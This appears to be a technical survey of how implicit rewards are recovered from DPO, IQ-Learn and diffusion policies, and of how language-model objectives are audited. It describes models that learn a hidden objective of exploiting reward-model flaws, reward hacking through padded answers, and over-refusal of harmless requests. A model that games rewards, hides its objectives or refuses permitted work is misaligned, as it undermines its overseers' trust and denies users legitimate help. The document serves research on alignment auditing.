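Checking that a model's behaviour is optimal for its implicit reward doesn't show that the reward is correct, because the check can't fail. If r(x,y) = β log(π/π_ref), then π_ref exp(r/β) equals π, so the best policy for this reward is the model itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point this out about DPO, but it holds for any two models that can write the same responses and for any positive β. A model trained on reversed preference labels would therefore pass, and so would a network with random weights.

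High scores are also poor evidence that training favoured the right responses, because the average implicit reward of a model's own responses is β KL(π‖π_ref), which is never negative. In the example with two responses, this average is 0.9 × 0.059 − 0.1 × 0.161 = 0.037, and it would be the same if training had favoured the other response.

Low implicit rewards can also mislead. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why preferred responses often become less likely during DPO, even as their lead over the rejected ones grows. The implicit reward averaged over the reference model's responses is −β KL(π_ref‖π), so it falls as the trained model diverges from the reference model. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of it, so their implicit rewards fall too. An auditor would be wrong to conclude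 from these negative values that the model had learned to disfavor the preferred responses.

A useful test needs evidence from outside the two models that the implicit reward could fail to predict, such as human comparisons the developer didn't use in training. DPO doesn't give the model a numerical reward, so the dataset of training comparisons is the closest thing to a training reward that an auditor could inspect.

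The formula also applies to a model trained with RLHF. If reinforcement learning found the best policy, the implicit reward should equal the reward model's score plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A developer who kept the reward model could check this, and any other difference would show where training fell short of the best policy.

### Reading the reward token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, so β log(π/π_ref) can also be computed for each token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that this per-token number equals the token's reward plus the change in the value function from before the token to after it, so it can't be read as the reward for that token alone.

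They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with no discounting. The reference model adds β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward for each token, so the soft Bellman equation is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s').

A soft agent's choices satisfy β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Combining the two equations gives

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s).

The right-hand side is the token's reward plus a potential-shaping term. This sum is an advantage, which measures how much choosing the token improves on the outcome expected beforehand.

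For example, suppose a grader gives 1 point for one particular three-token answer and 0 for any other. The table shows the result of perfect training with β = 0.1.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Probability under the trained model | 91.8% | 99.9% | 99.995% | 91.7% |
| Grader's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
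| Implicit reward | 0.452 | 0.230 | 0.069 | 0.751 |

The last token earned the point but has the smallest implicit reward, because the model was already likely to succeed by then and the token raised its chances only slightly. The first token has the largest implicit reward because the reference model seldom chose it and earning the point depended on it.

When we add up the three tokens' implicit rewards, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the grader's 1 point minus the prompt's value of 0.249. The total for a response is identified up to the prompt term, as before, but how the reward is distributed over its tokens isn't identified at all. A grader who scored every token by its implicit reward would have produced the same model. That grader would give these three tokens 0.452, 0.230 and 0.069 points and deduct points for the first token that departed from the answer. Rafailov, Hejna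 and colleagues prove that comparisons between complete responses can't determine that distribution either, because rewards that differ by potential shaping imply the same preferences.

Token scores can still help locate mistakes. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of an online post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed mainly at the tokens containing the two errors, although training had compared only whole summaries. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative. An auditor could use such scores to find where a response gets better or worse by the model's estimate, but not to find which words the training process rewarded.

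An auditor can use the same equations to see what the implicit reward favours when it is optimised more strongly. The most probable response under a DPO model is the one with the highest sum of reward and β log π_ref. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues searched for probable summaries by keeping the five best partial responses at each step, which raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10–15%. When they kept more than five, the summaries became extremely long and GPT-4 preferred them less often. The implicit reward apparently overvalued length, which was less obvious under ordinary sampling.

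### One Q-function learned from demonstrations

IQ-Learn, the imitation method that Garg and colleagues developed, leaves the reward implicit in a value network. It learns from an expert's recorded states, actions and next states. Many earlier methods trained a reward network and a policy against each other, whereas IQ-Learn trains a single soft Q-function. The policy is proportional to exp(Q), and the reward for a step is Q(s,a) − γV(s'). For continuous actions such as joint movements, calculating V exactly takes too much computation, so Garg and colleagues also train a policy network.

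A Q-function determines the reward, but this helps an auditor only if training determined the level of Q in each state. IQ-Learn maximizes the average implied reward of the expert's steps, minus (1 − γ) times the average value of the starting states, minus a penalty on large rewards. Kang shows that the first two terms together equal the average log-probability that the network gives to the expert's actions. Adding any function of the state to Q leaves this log-probability unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the rewards that fit the expert's actions equally well is learned.

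Suppose we apply IQ-Learn with γ = 0.9 to a long record of the agent that switches 80% of the time in A and 50% in B. If the penalty is a small multiple of the squared reward, IQ-Learn returns rewards of about −1.01 for staying in A, 0.16 for switching in A, −0.06 for staying in B and 0.15 for switching in B. Of all the rewards that fit the agent's behavior, these have the smallest average square, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. IQ-Learn would return them whether the true reward made the two states equally valuable or made B worth 2 more than A.

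The weights depend on how much time the agent spends in each state, and therefore on the environment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. The expert's choices alone can't explain such a close match, so the penalty must have happened to favour a reward close to the true one on that task.

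Garg and colleagues suggest making the reward explicit by training a separate reward model on the finished Q-function. An auditor could query this model more easily, but it would only copy the reward that the penalty had selected. Kang's remedy is to use an anchor action with a known reward. The choice of reward would then depend on a fact about the task instead of the penalty, provided the assumed reward is correct.

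### Robot policies based on diffusion

Diffusion policies generate a robot's movements by starting from a random action and removing noise from it in small steps. The network learns a score to guide these steps, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the action.

For a soft expert, log π(a|s) equals (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ. The score is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since V(s) is the same for every action, the score equals the gradient of Q divided by τ. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover Q. Integrating the score along a path from one action to another gives the difference between their Q-values, in units of τ. The level of Q in each state remains unknown, so the result ranks actions within a state but not across states. For example, a robot's score might show that a firm grip on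 a bottle is better than a loose one, but not whether holding the bottle is better than having put it down.

A standard diffusion network may not even rank actions consistently. It outputs a direction for each action, and these directions need not be the slopes of a single function. Adding them up along two different paths between the same two actions can therefore give different answers. Action 1 could then appear better than action 2, action 2 better than action 3, and action 3 better than action 1, which no reward function could explain.

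Ji and colleagues' system, EnergyFlow, guarantees a consistent ranking of actions. Its network outputs one number, called the energy, for each action in each state, and the system computes the score from the energy's slope. If the score's error never exceeds some bound, the error in comparing two actions is at most that bound times the distance between the actions.

EnergyFlow completed 93.8% of attempts on average across five simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 91.2% for a standard diffusion policy. So on these tasks, a developer could have made the ranking recoverable without lowering the average success rate.

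Ji and colleagues also used the recovered numbers as a reward for training new agents. Agents trained on the raw numbers stopped improving early, which the researchers attribute to the agents tending to stay in states common in the demonstrations. Subtracting the average energy of 16 random actions in each state solved this problem, and the new agents did almost as well as agents trained on a detailed, hand-designed reward. This correction is another normalization because it fixes an average in every state. The recovered numbers also reflect each action's long-run value to the expert, so an agent can do well by following them even if nobody knows the expert's immediate rewards.

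### The records an auditor needs

| Method | What the developer has after training | What an auditor can compute | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, whole responses | A language model | The reward, up to one unknown number per prompt | The reference model and β |
| DPO, token by token | The same language model | Each token's advantage, which is its reward up to potential shaping | The reference model and β |
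| IQ-Learn | A soft Q-network | One reward that fits, selected by the penalty | γ and the next states, plus a known reward such as an anchor's to check the penalty's choice |
| Standard diffusion policy | A score network | Directions in which actions improve, which may be inconsistent | Evidence that the directions are slopes of one function |
| EnergyFlow | An energy network | Differences in Q within each state, in units of τ | τ for the scale; for rewards, also γ, the transition probabilities and the level of Q in each state |

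For DPO, losing the reference model is the most damaging, because the reward depends on how the trained model differs from it. Without the reference model, the trained model π is compatible with every possible reward for whole responses, because for any reward r, a reference model with probabilities proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) would have led to the same π.

When the reference model isn't available, *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, sets π_ref to 1 for every response. The implicit reward then becomes β times the log-probability of the response, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose training raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000, and lowers another's from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.230 and −0.069. Without the reference model, they become −1.151 and −0.760, so the response that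 training discouraged appears better because it was much more likely than the other before training.

A similar model is a poor substitute for the actual reference model. Qi and colleagues use the checkpoint from just before preference training, typically a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. If an auditor used the original pretrained model instead, the implicit reward would also include everything that the fine-tuning changed. These changes vary from response to response, so they don't cancel when the auditor compares responses. The right checkpoint may never have been public. When Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues had no suitable reference model for a dialogue task, they made one by fine-tuning an existing model on the preferred responses. A developer might delete such a model after training, and an auditor couldn't reconstruct it from the final one.

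The auditor also needs both models' log-probabilities for responses that the auditor chooses. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. An interface that returns probabilities only for text the model has just written is not enough.

Losing β does less harm, because β only multiplies every implicit reward by the same positive number. Without it, the auditor can still rank responses to the same prompt and compare the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, but cannot recover the rewards' absolute size, just as when τ is unknown. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment, and over that range the implicit reward for doubling a response's probability goes from 0.035 to 3.5. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, an auditor with the human comparisons could estimate β by finding the value that best predicts them.

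The auditor has to know which training method the developer used, because the same weights imply different rewards under different methods. For example, if the developer trained the model with an entropy bonus and no reference model, the implied reward would be τ times the response's log-probability, up to the prompt term. An auditor who divided the model's probabilities by an earlier checkpoint's would recover the wrong reward.

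## Attempts to reconstruct the objectives of language models

An auditor who has a language model's log-probabilities from before and after preference training can calculate its implicit reward directly. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to recover a reward from the text that models write. They tested their methods on models trained with a known reward so that they could check the answer.

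Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues provided the starting point in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They then collected non-toxic text from the trained models and toxic text from the originals, and fitted a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. This function was a weighted sum of the original model's internal features for the text.

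The reward recovered from the larger model classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 88.5% accuracy, slightly better than the reward model used in training. An exact copy would have had the same accuracy, so the recovered reward was different from the original. Its high accuracy may be due to the choice of text, because a reward fitted to toxic and non-toxic examples will separate them whatever the trained model's objective was.

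### Telling two models apart

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) and *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) also mainly used models trained to avoid toxic text. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) used models trained on five published reward models. All three studies gave the same prompts to a model before and after training, and fitted a reward that scored the trained model's responses higher.

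| Method | Models | Known reward | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Auditor | Seven, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A toxicity classifier, and a helpfulness reward model in a second test | Continuations of about 20 tokens, one from each model |
| Failure-aware method | Four, with 135 to 410 million parameters | The same toxicity classifier | 20,000 pairs for each model |
| IR³ | Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters | Five reward models, one at a time | 50,000 sets, each with one response from the trained model and four from the original |

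Suppose an auditor sees two responses to a prompt x, one from each model, and has to say which is which. If either order is equally likely, the log odds that the trained model π wrote y₁ and the reference model π_ref wrote y₂ are

log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

This is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, divided by β. A network that learned to tell the two models apart as well as possible would therefore have learned DPO's implicit reward, divided by β, up to an unknown constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove this for their sets of five responses. Their method doesn't require log-probabilities, so it suits an auditor who can only read the two models' outputs, but the auditor still needs the right reference model.

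Even an auditor who knew the exact reward couldn't identify the trained model's response every time. In the earlier example, training moved two equally likely responses to 90% and 10%. Half of all pairs would contain the same response twice, and the auditor would be right only 70% of the time. Bou and colleagues report accuracies of 75% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. Without an estimate of the best possible accuracy, we can't tell how much of the reward their method missed.

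### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown constant remains for each prompt, but say their method only needs a reward that faithfully explains how behaviour changed, not the exact training reward. The other two studies assume that the reward depends only on the response. This leaves a single unknown constant across all prompts, provided any response can follow any prompt.

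The assumption that the reward doesn't depend on the prompt was correct for a classifier that scored only the toxicity of the response. It would fail for a model that learned when to refuse. "I can't help with that" should score well after a request for help with a weapon and badly after a request for a recipe, but a reward that ignores the prompt would give it the same score in both cases.

The data can't determine the scale of the reward, so the methods also fix it by setting either how random the comparisons are or how large the gap between scores must be.

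Bou and colleagues use Bayesian inference, which adds a further assumption. They start with a bell-shaped distribution, centred on zero, for the weight of each feature, and update it as they see more pairs. This gives a distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. If the pairs contain no information about a feature, the distribution for its weight stays centred on zero. The average reward therefore favours small weights, much as the penalty in IQ-Learn favours small rewards.

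They ran the inference in five rounds, starting each round from the previous round's distribution, and took a narrower distribution to mean less ambiguity. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance, which measures its volume, was −196 with one round and −897 with five. Accuracy on pairs barely changed, at 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five, although the five-round reward was better at ranking single texts by toxicity.

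A narrow distribution shows that few rewards of the assumed form fit the data well. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features, the distribution narrows around the wrong reward. The five rounds don't themselves add information, because exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether it uses the same data all at once or in batches. Any difference would come from the approximation that made the calculation feasible.

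The distribution is more useful for flagging unfamiliar text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the recovered reward distinguished the affected responses from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the method itself, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features move away from their average. An auditor can use the variance to find responses that the method has no basis for scoring, but it wouldn't reveal a consistent error about familiar ones.

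Patel and colleagues try to narrow the choice of reward by focusing on "failures", the pairs of responses that the current reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally. They add a correction to the reward, trained only on these pairs, and require a wider gap between the two responses' scores. They prove that this shrinks the set of acceptable rewards.

An additional requirement can shrink the set of candidate rewards even if it rules out the true one. For example, if the toxicity classifier gave two harmless continuations almost the same score, requiring a wide gap between them would push the recovered reward away from the classifier's scores.

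### Comparing the recovered reward with the true one

The results from Patel and colleagues are consistent with this concern. The table shows three versions of their method for the 410-million-parameter model. The ranking score uses the same scale as before, where 0.5 is chance. The distance ignores differences in the scale and level of the two rewards, and lower is better.

| Version | Ranking score | Distance from the true reward |
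|---|---|---|
| No special treatment of failures | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified using toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failures identified without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that ranked responses best was the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels came closest, but their table contradicts this. Toxicity labels helped to recover the reward, but an auditor would have them only after guessing that the training had targeted toxicity.

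On 10,000 comments from another dataset, the version without labels agreed with human toxicity labels 5.4 percentage points more often than the standard method, which makes it a better toxicity detector. However, the distances suggest that it is not a better account of the model's objective.

Beigi and colleagues report a closer match, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards across the five reward models. The two rewards also agreed on about 89% to 93% of the responses in the top tenth. Agreement on these responses matters because training a model to maximize a flawed reward pushes it toward the responses with the highest scores.

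These comparisons are the most direct evidence in any of the studies, but an outside auditor could not repeat them without the original reward model. They also depend on having enough data. With 5,000 sets of responses instead of 50,000, the rank correlation for one reward model fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

### Turning scores into explanations

Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to help auditors see what a response-scoring network rewards. This second network breaks down the first one's internal activity into a small number of active features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the recovered reward by a known amount. They then look for features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward in examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted.

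For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For one that refused too many harmless requests, they found 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Scores based on these features distinguished hacked responses from others at 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward the model had been trained on.

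The researchers then penalized the suspect features in further training. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is a useful repair but weaker evidence about the original objective, since penalizing stock refusals should reduce them whatever their cause. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each type of hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding types nobody has anticipated.

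*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes objectives in words. Its system, Obj-Disco, uses checkpoints saved during training and the reward for the responses at each checkpoint. It therefore explains a reward that the auditor can already query, rather than recovering an unknown one.

Obj-Disco first finds prompts where its current explanation predicts the reward badly. A language model examines how responses to these prompts changed during training and proposes objectives, such as giving longer answers. Another model scores responses on each one. Obj-Disco selects the objective that most improves the reward prediction, and keeps it if different judges score it similarly and its average score follows a regular trend during training. It outputs a short list of weighted objectives.

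In some tests, the researchers built the true reward from three written objectives, such as thoroughness and clarity. In others, they used published reward models as the true reward. New models trained on the objectives that Obj-Disco found earned more than 90% of the true reward earned by models trained directly on the true reward.

That percentage depends on where the reward's zero is. Suppose a model earns a true reward of 8 before training, 10 after training on the true reward, and 9 after training on the written objectives. Training on the written objectives then gives 90% of the reward that training on the true reward gives, but only half the improvement. Subtracting 8 from every reward would lower the percentage to 50% without changing the optimal behaviour.

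Obj-Disco can also give different explanations of the same training. In one experiment, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a reward for helpfulness, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. In 20 runs, it found at least one objective that a judge model classified as misaligned. In one run, it reported that training had made the model more permissive about illegal acts, but in another it reported that training had reduced the model's explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities.

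Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results vary between runs. When two objectives usually rise together, such as detail and length, several combinations can predict the reward about equally well. An auditor with access to the reward knows its values but can still describe it in more than one way. The auditor could treat the objectives as leads to check, giving more attention to those that recur across runs.

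### What retraining on the recovered reward can test

All four of these later studies also train the original model on the reward or objectives they recovered and compare it with a model trained on the true reward. Patel and colleagues found that about 6% of the retrained model's responses were toxic, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for training on the true reward. Bou and colleagues found that their rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did.

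A good match in behaviour can be misleading, because copying a model's behaviour doesn't require knowing its reward. Beigi and colleagues compared their method with imitation and DPO, neither of which builds a separate reward model. Imitation trains directly on the audited model's responses, while DPO treats those responses as preferred to the original model's.

| Model | Average true reward | How often GPT-4 preferred it to the audited model |
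|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Audited model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO matched the audited model's behaviour most closely. Beigi and colleagues expected this and value their method because an auditor can break its reward into parts. But the result shows that similar behaviour is no evidence that the reward network captures anything beyond that behaviour.

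Every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so retraining the reference model on that reward, with the matching KL penalty, would ideally reproduce the audited model regardless of how it was trained. For example, a developer might have fine-tuned the model to copy polite replies written by people, without using a reward. An auditor could still compare the audited model with the reference model, infer a "reward for politeness", retrain the reference model on it and reproduce the behaviour.

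Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour on the prompts used in the test. Suppose one reward penalizes insults and another penalizes swear words. If every insult in the test contains a swear word and every swear word is part of an insult, retraining on either reward would have the same effect. The two rewards would score a politely phrased insult or a friendly message full of swearing differently, but an auditor who never tried such cases would not notice.

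The test is even easier to pass if it uses only a single summary statistic. For example, a model that answered every prompt with a full stop would have a toxicity rate of 0%. Studies that also compare the quality or overall distribution of responses, as Beigi and colleagues do, can rule out this solution, but they can't rule out a reward that differs from the true one only on untested prompts.

Failing the retraining test is more informative than passing it. When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on their first-round reward, it began to produce fragments such as "Edit. And". Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever the reward scores highly, including text that neither of the original models would write, so it can expose errors that the pairs used to fit the reward would never reveal. Retraining is a good way to test whether a reward is safe to optimize, but that is a different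 question from whether the audited model was pursuing it.

These studies mainly test whether a reward fits known scores or labels, or whether a newly trained model behaves like the old one. The more demanding test is still to predict the audited model's own behaviour in cases where plausible rewards disagree, such as a polite threat.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model an objective and tested whether people who didn't know the objective could find it.

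Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in the reward models that score language models. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also began to exploit others described in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

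Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, using prompts designed to make the model reveal its behaviour, and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders.

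The teams described what the model was trying to do without needing a reward function. Their description led to testable predictions, such as that the model would also try to exploit any new flaw in reward models that it learned about. A reward function fitted to the model's responses might have given high values to chocolate in recipes and many other oddities without showing what connected them.

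The teams also had to work without knowing what to look for, whereas the researchers in the reconstruction studies knew the true reward and chose prompts to suit it. Bou et al. and Patel et al., for example, looked for a reward that penalized toxicity using prompts selected for research on toxic text. A blind version would be straightforward. One group could train a model on a secret reward, and another could try to recover the reward and predict the model's responses to new prompts.

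The planted objective may have been unusually easy to find for anyone with the training data, because the invented documents described the flaws explicitly. There might be no such documents for an objective that emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning. Only one team lacked the weights and data, so its failure could also reflect its skill or luck. Chen and colleagues raise the further limitation that the study concerned a single objective known to its organizers, whereas developers often can't anticipate everything a model will learn.

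## Oversight with and without an explicit reward model

A developer who trained an agent against an explicit reward model can give an overseer the reward that the reconstruction studies tried to recover. How much this helps the overseer depends on the task. If the reward is implicit, the overseer can still do some of the same work, provided the developer kept both the trained model and the reference model.

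| Task | With an explicit reward model | With an implicit reward, both models kept |
|---|---|---|
| Score outputs the policy would never produce | Yes | Yes |
| Test the objective before training on it | Yes | Only after training one model to define it |
| Correct the objective | Edit the reward model and retrain the policy | Add a known bonus or penalty and train further |
| Compare two versions | Score the same responses with both | The same, using each version's own reference model and β |
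| Detect drift between objective and policy | Check the policy against the reward model | Check it against a saved copy of the earlier policy |

A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so even a response too rare to sample has an implicit reward. If its probability is 10⁻³⁸ under the reference model and 10⁻⁴⁰ under the trained one, and β is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × log 0.01, or −0.46. *GIFT* (2025), which proposes a training method related to DPO, criticizes DPO for learning only from pairwise comparisons, whereas an explicit reward model gives continuous scores for arbitrary prompts. This limits what DPO can learn from, but after training, the trained and reference models together also give continuous scores.

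Testing the reward in advance is harder under DPO, because the reward takes shape as the policy trains. An explicit reward model exists before the policy does, so an overseer can try it on dangerous requests and have it fixed before any policy is trained on it. A developer using DPO can get around this by using the DPO model only as a reward model, testing it, and then training a different policy on its scores. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes this use of implicit rewards, including token-level scores for reinforcement learning. The workaround requires an extra training run, and the second policy may still learn an objective that differs from the tested reward.

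A developer can make some corrections without knowing the reward. If the developer adds a known term g(x,y) to the implicit reward, the new best policy is proportional to π(y|x) exp(g(x,y)/β), where π is the existing model. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.2 on a type of response divides its odds against unpenalized responses by e², or about 7.4. The developer can train towards this policy using only π and g.

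Oversight without an explicit reward model is weakest at detecting drift. If a developer fine-tunes a DPO model for another six months, the overseer needs a frozen copy of the earlier model for comparison, because any model is optimal for its own implicit reward. The frozen copy's implicit reward can then score the new model's responses, and a falling average would show that the policy has moved away from the old objective.

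### The same data, two kinds of reward model

These comparisons assume both kinds of reward are equally accurate. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training both kinds from the same language models, on the same preference data and with the same loss function. The explicit reward is a weighted sum of the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref).

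They trained on 2,000 comparisons of chat responses or 1,000 comparisons of solutions to maths problems, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the better response, averaged over the six models. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
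| Chat | Chat responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward models did much worse than the explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better than the explicit ones when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, but Razin and colleagues don't explain why.

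In a smaller experiment that isolates the problem, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", to disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

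Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes a language model's probabilities. When responses are one token long and the network's internal representations are held fixed, a training step on "yes" and "no" changes only the output weights for those two tokens. The relative odds of "certainly" and "nope" don't change, so the implicit reward gets no better at ranking them. In longer responses the effect can reverse, because making "yes" more likely after an opening lowers the probability of other words that could follow it, including "certainly". An explicit reward model instead scores the internal representation, which is often similar for sentences with similar meanings.

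They also tested other explanations, including that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained both kinds of model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit ones 98.0%, but the implicit models wrote no correct routes.

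Their theory explains how this is possible. Every correct answer can score at least δ above every wrong one without the total probability of correct answers rising by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started out solving one problem in a trillion could therefore score every correct answer above every wrong one while solving only one problem in 45 million.

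The gap also remained when the researchers removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the representations of every response token instead of only the last. Neither difference therefore explains the gap. Their proof about unseen tokens covers only the simplified case, but the experiments trained whole networks on responses of ordinary length.

These results favour the explicit model for an overseer who wants a stand-in for human judgement. The implicit reward still records how training changed the policy. If reworded good answers have low implicit rewards, training has made the policy less likely than the reference model to write them. An overseer who relied on an explicit model that scored those answers correctly would miss this defect in a policy trained by DPO on the same data.

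### Published reward models on a harder test

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 published reward models and scoring methods on whether they adapt to what a user asks for. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt that it suits best. For example, in one prompt the user wants a precise definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and in another the user wants an explanation for a workshop with teenagers.

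The closest comparison is between two versions of Tulu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward model chose correctly between two responses 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model's implicit reward. With four responses, the explicit model picked the best one 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward did so 31.1% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

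These results agree with those of Razin and colleagues but are weaker evidence about the two designs, because the models in the benchmark differ in training data and Zhou and Li did not retrain the Tulu pair under matched conditions. Data and training can matter more than the type of reward. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit model, scored 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on sets of four, which is no better than chance and below both DPO models in the benchmark. Even the best explicit model picked a wrong response in about half of the sets of four.

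The DPO models were about as sensitive to prompt wording as the most accurate explicit model. They gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a request 59% and 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the explicit model. The paraphrase experiment changed the wording of the responses rather than the prompts, so its results are consistent with this.

### Correcting one bias and causing another

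A policy trained on an explicit reward may still learn a different objective, as the CoinRun agent showed. Developers also can't assume that correcting the reward model will change the policy as intended.

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a published reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward, a common remedy for reward models that favour long answers. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

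They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out this kind of failure, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so it depends on what the reference model tends to write as well as on the reward. Suppose a length penalty favors short answers. If one reference model's short answers are mostly careful and another's are mostly blunt guesses, the same corrected reward will produce a careful policy from the first and an overconfident one from the second, even though it gives the fixed test responses the same scores in both cases.

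This weakens the case for explicit models, because testing the objective before training was one of their main advantages. These tests can still expose an error, such as a high score for instructions to build a weapon. But the developer has to optimize the corrected reward and examine the result to find out whether a correction worked. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference models while tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. The optimization can be a short training run or a choice of the highest-scoring of several responses. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

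### Means mistaken for ends

An explicit reward model may not contain a reward in the sense used here, because people who compare two pieces of behaviour often consider where each is heading as well as what it has achieved so far. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant needs to distinguish these cases to decide whether to look for healthier ice cream.

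Suppose a person compares two steps from the same state, one to s₁ and the other to s₂, and judges each by the reward so far plus the value of the state it reaches. The reward so far is the same for both steps, so the person's preference depends on V(s₁) − V(s₂). The standard method for training reward models assumes that people add up only the rewards they have seen, so it attributes the same preference to r(s₁) − r(s₂). Marklund and colleagues prove that if such comparisons connect all the states, directly or through chains, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

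They show how badly this can turn out with an agent that moves between three states. In the first state, it receives no reward and has some chance at each step, say 1 in 15, of moving to the second. In the second, it receives a reward of -1 per step and can either stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward, say 20, and returns the agent to the first state.

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
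|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| On the way | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

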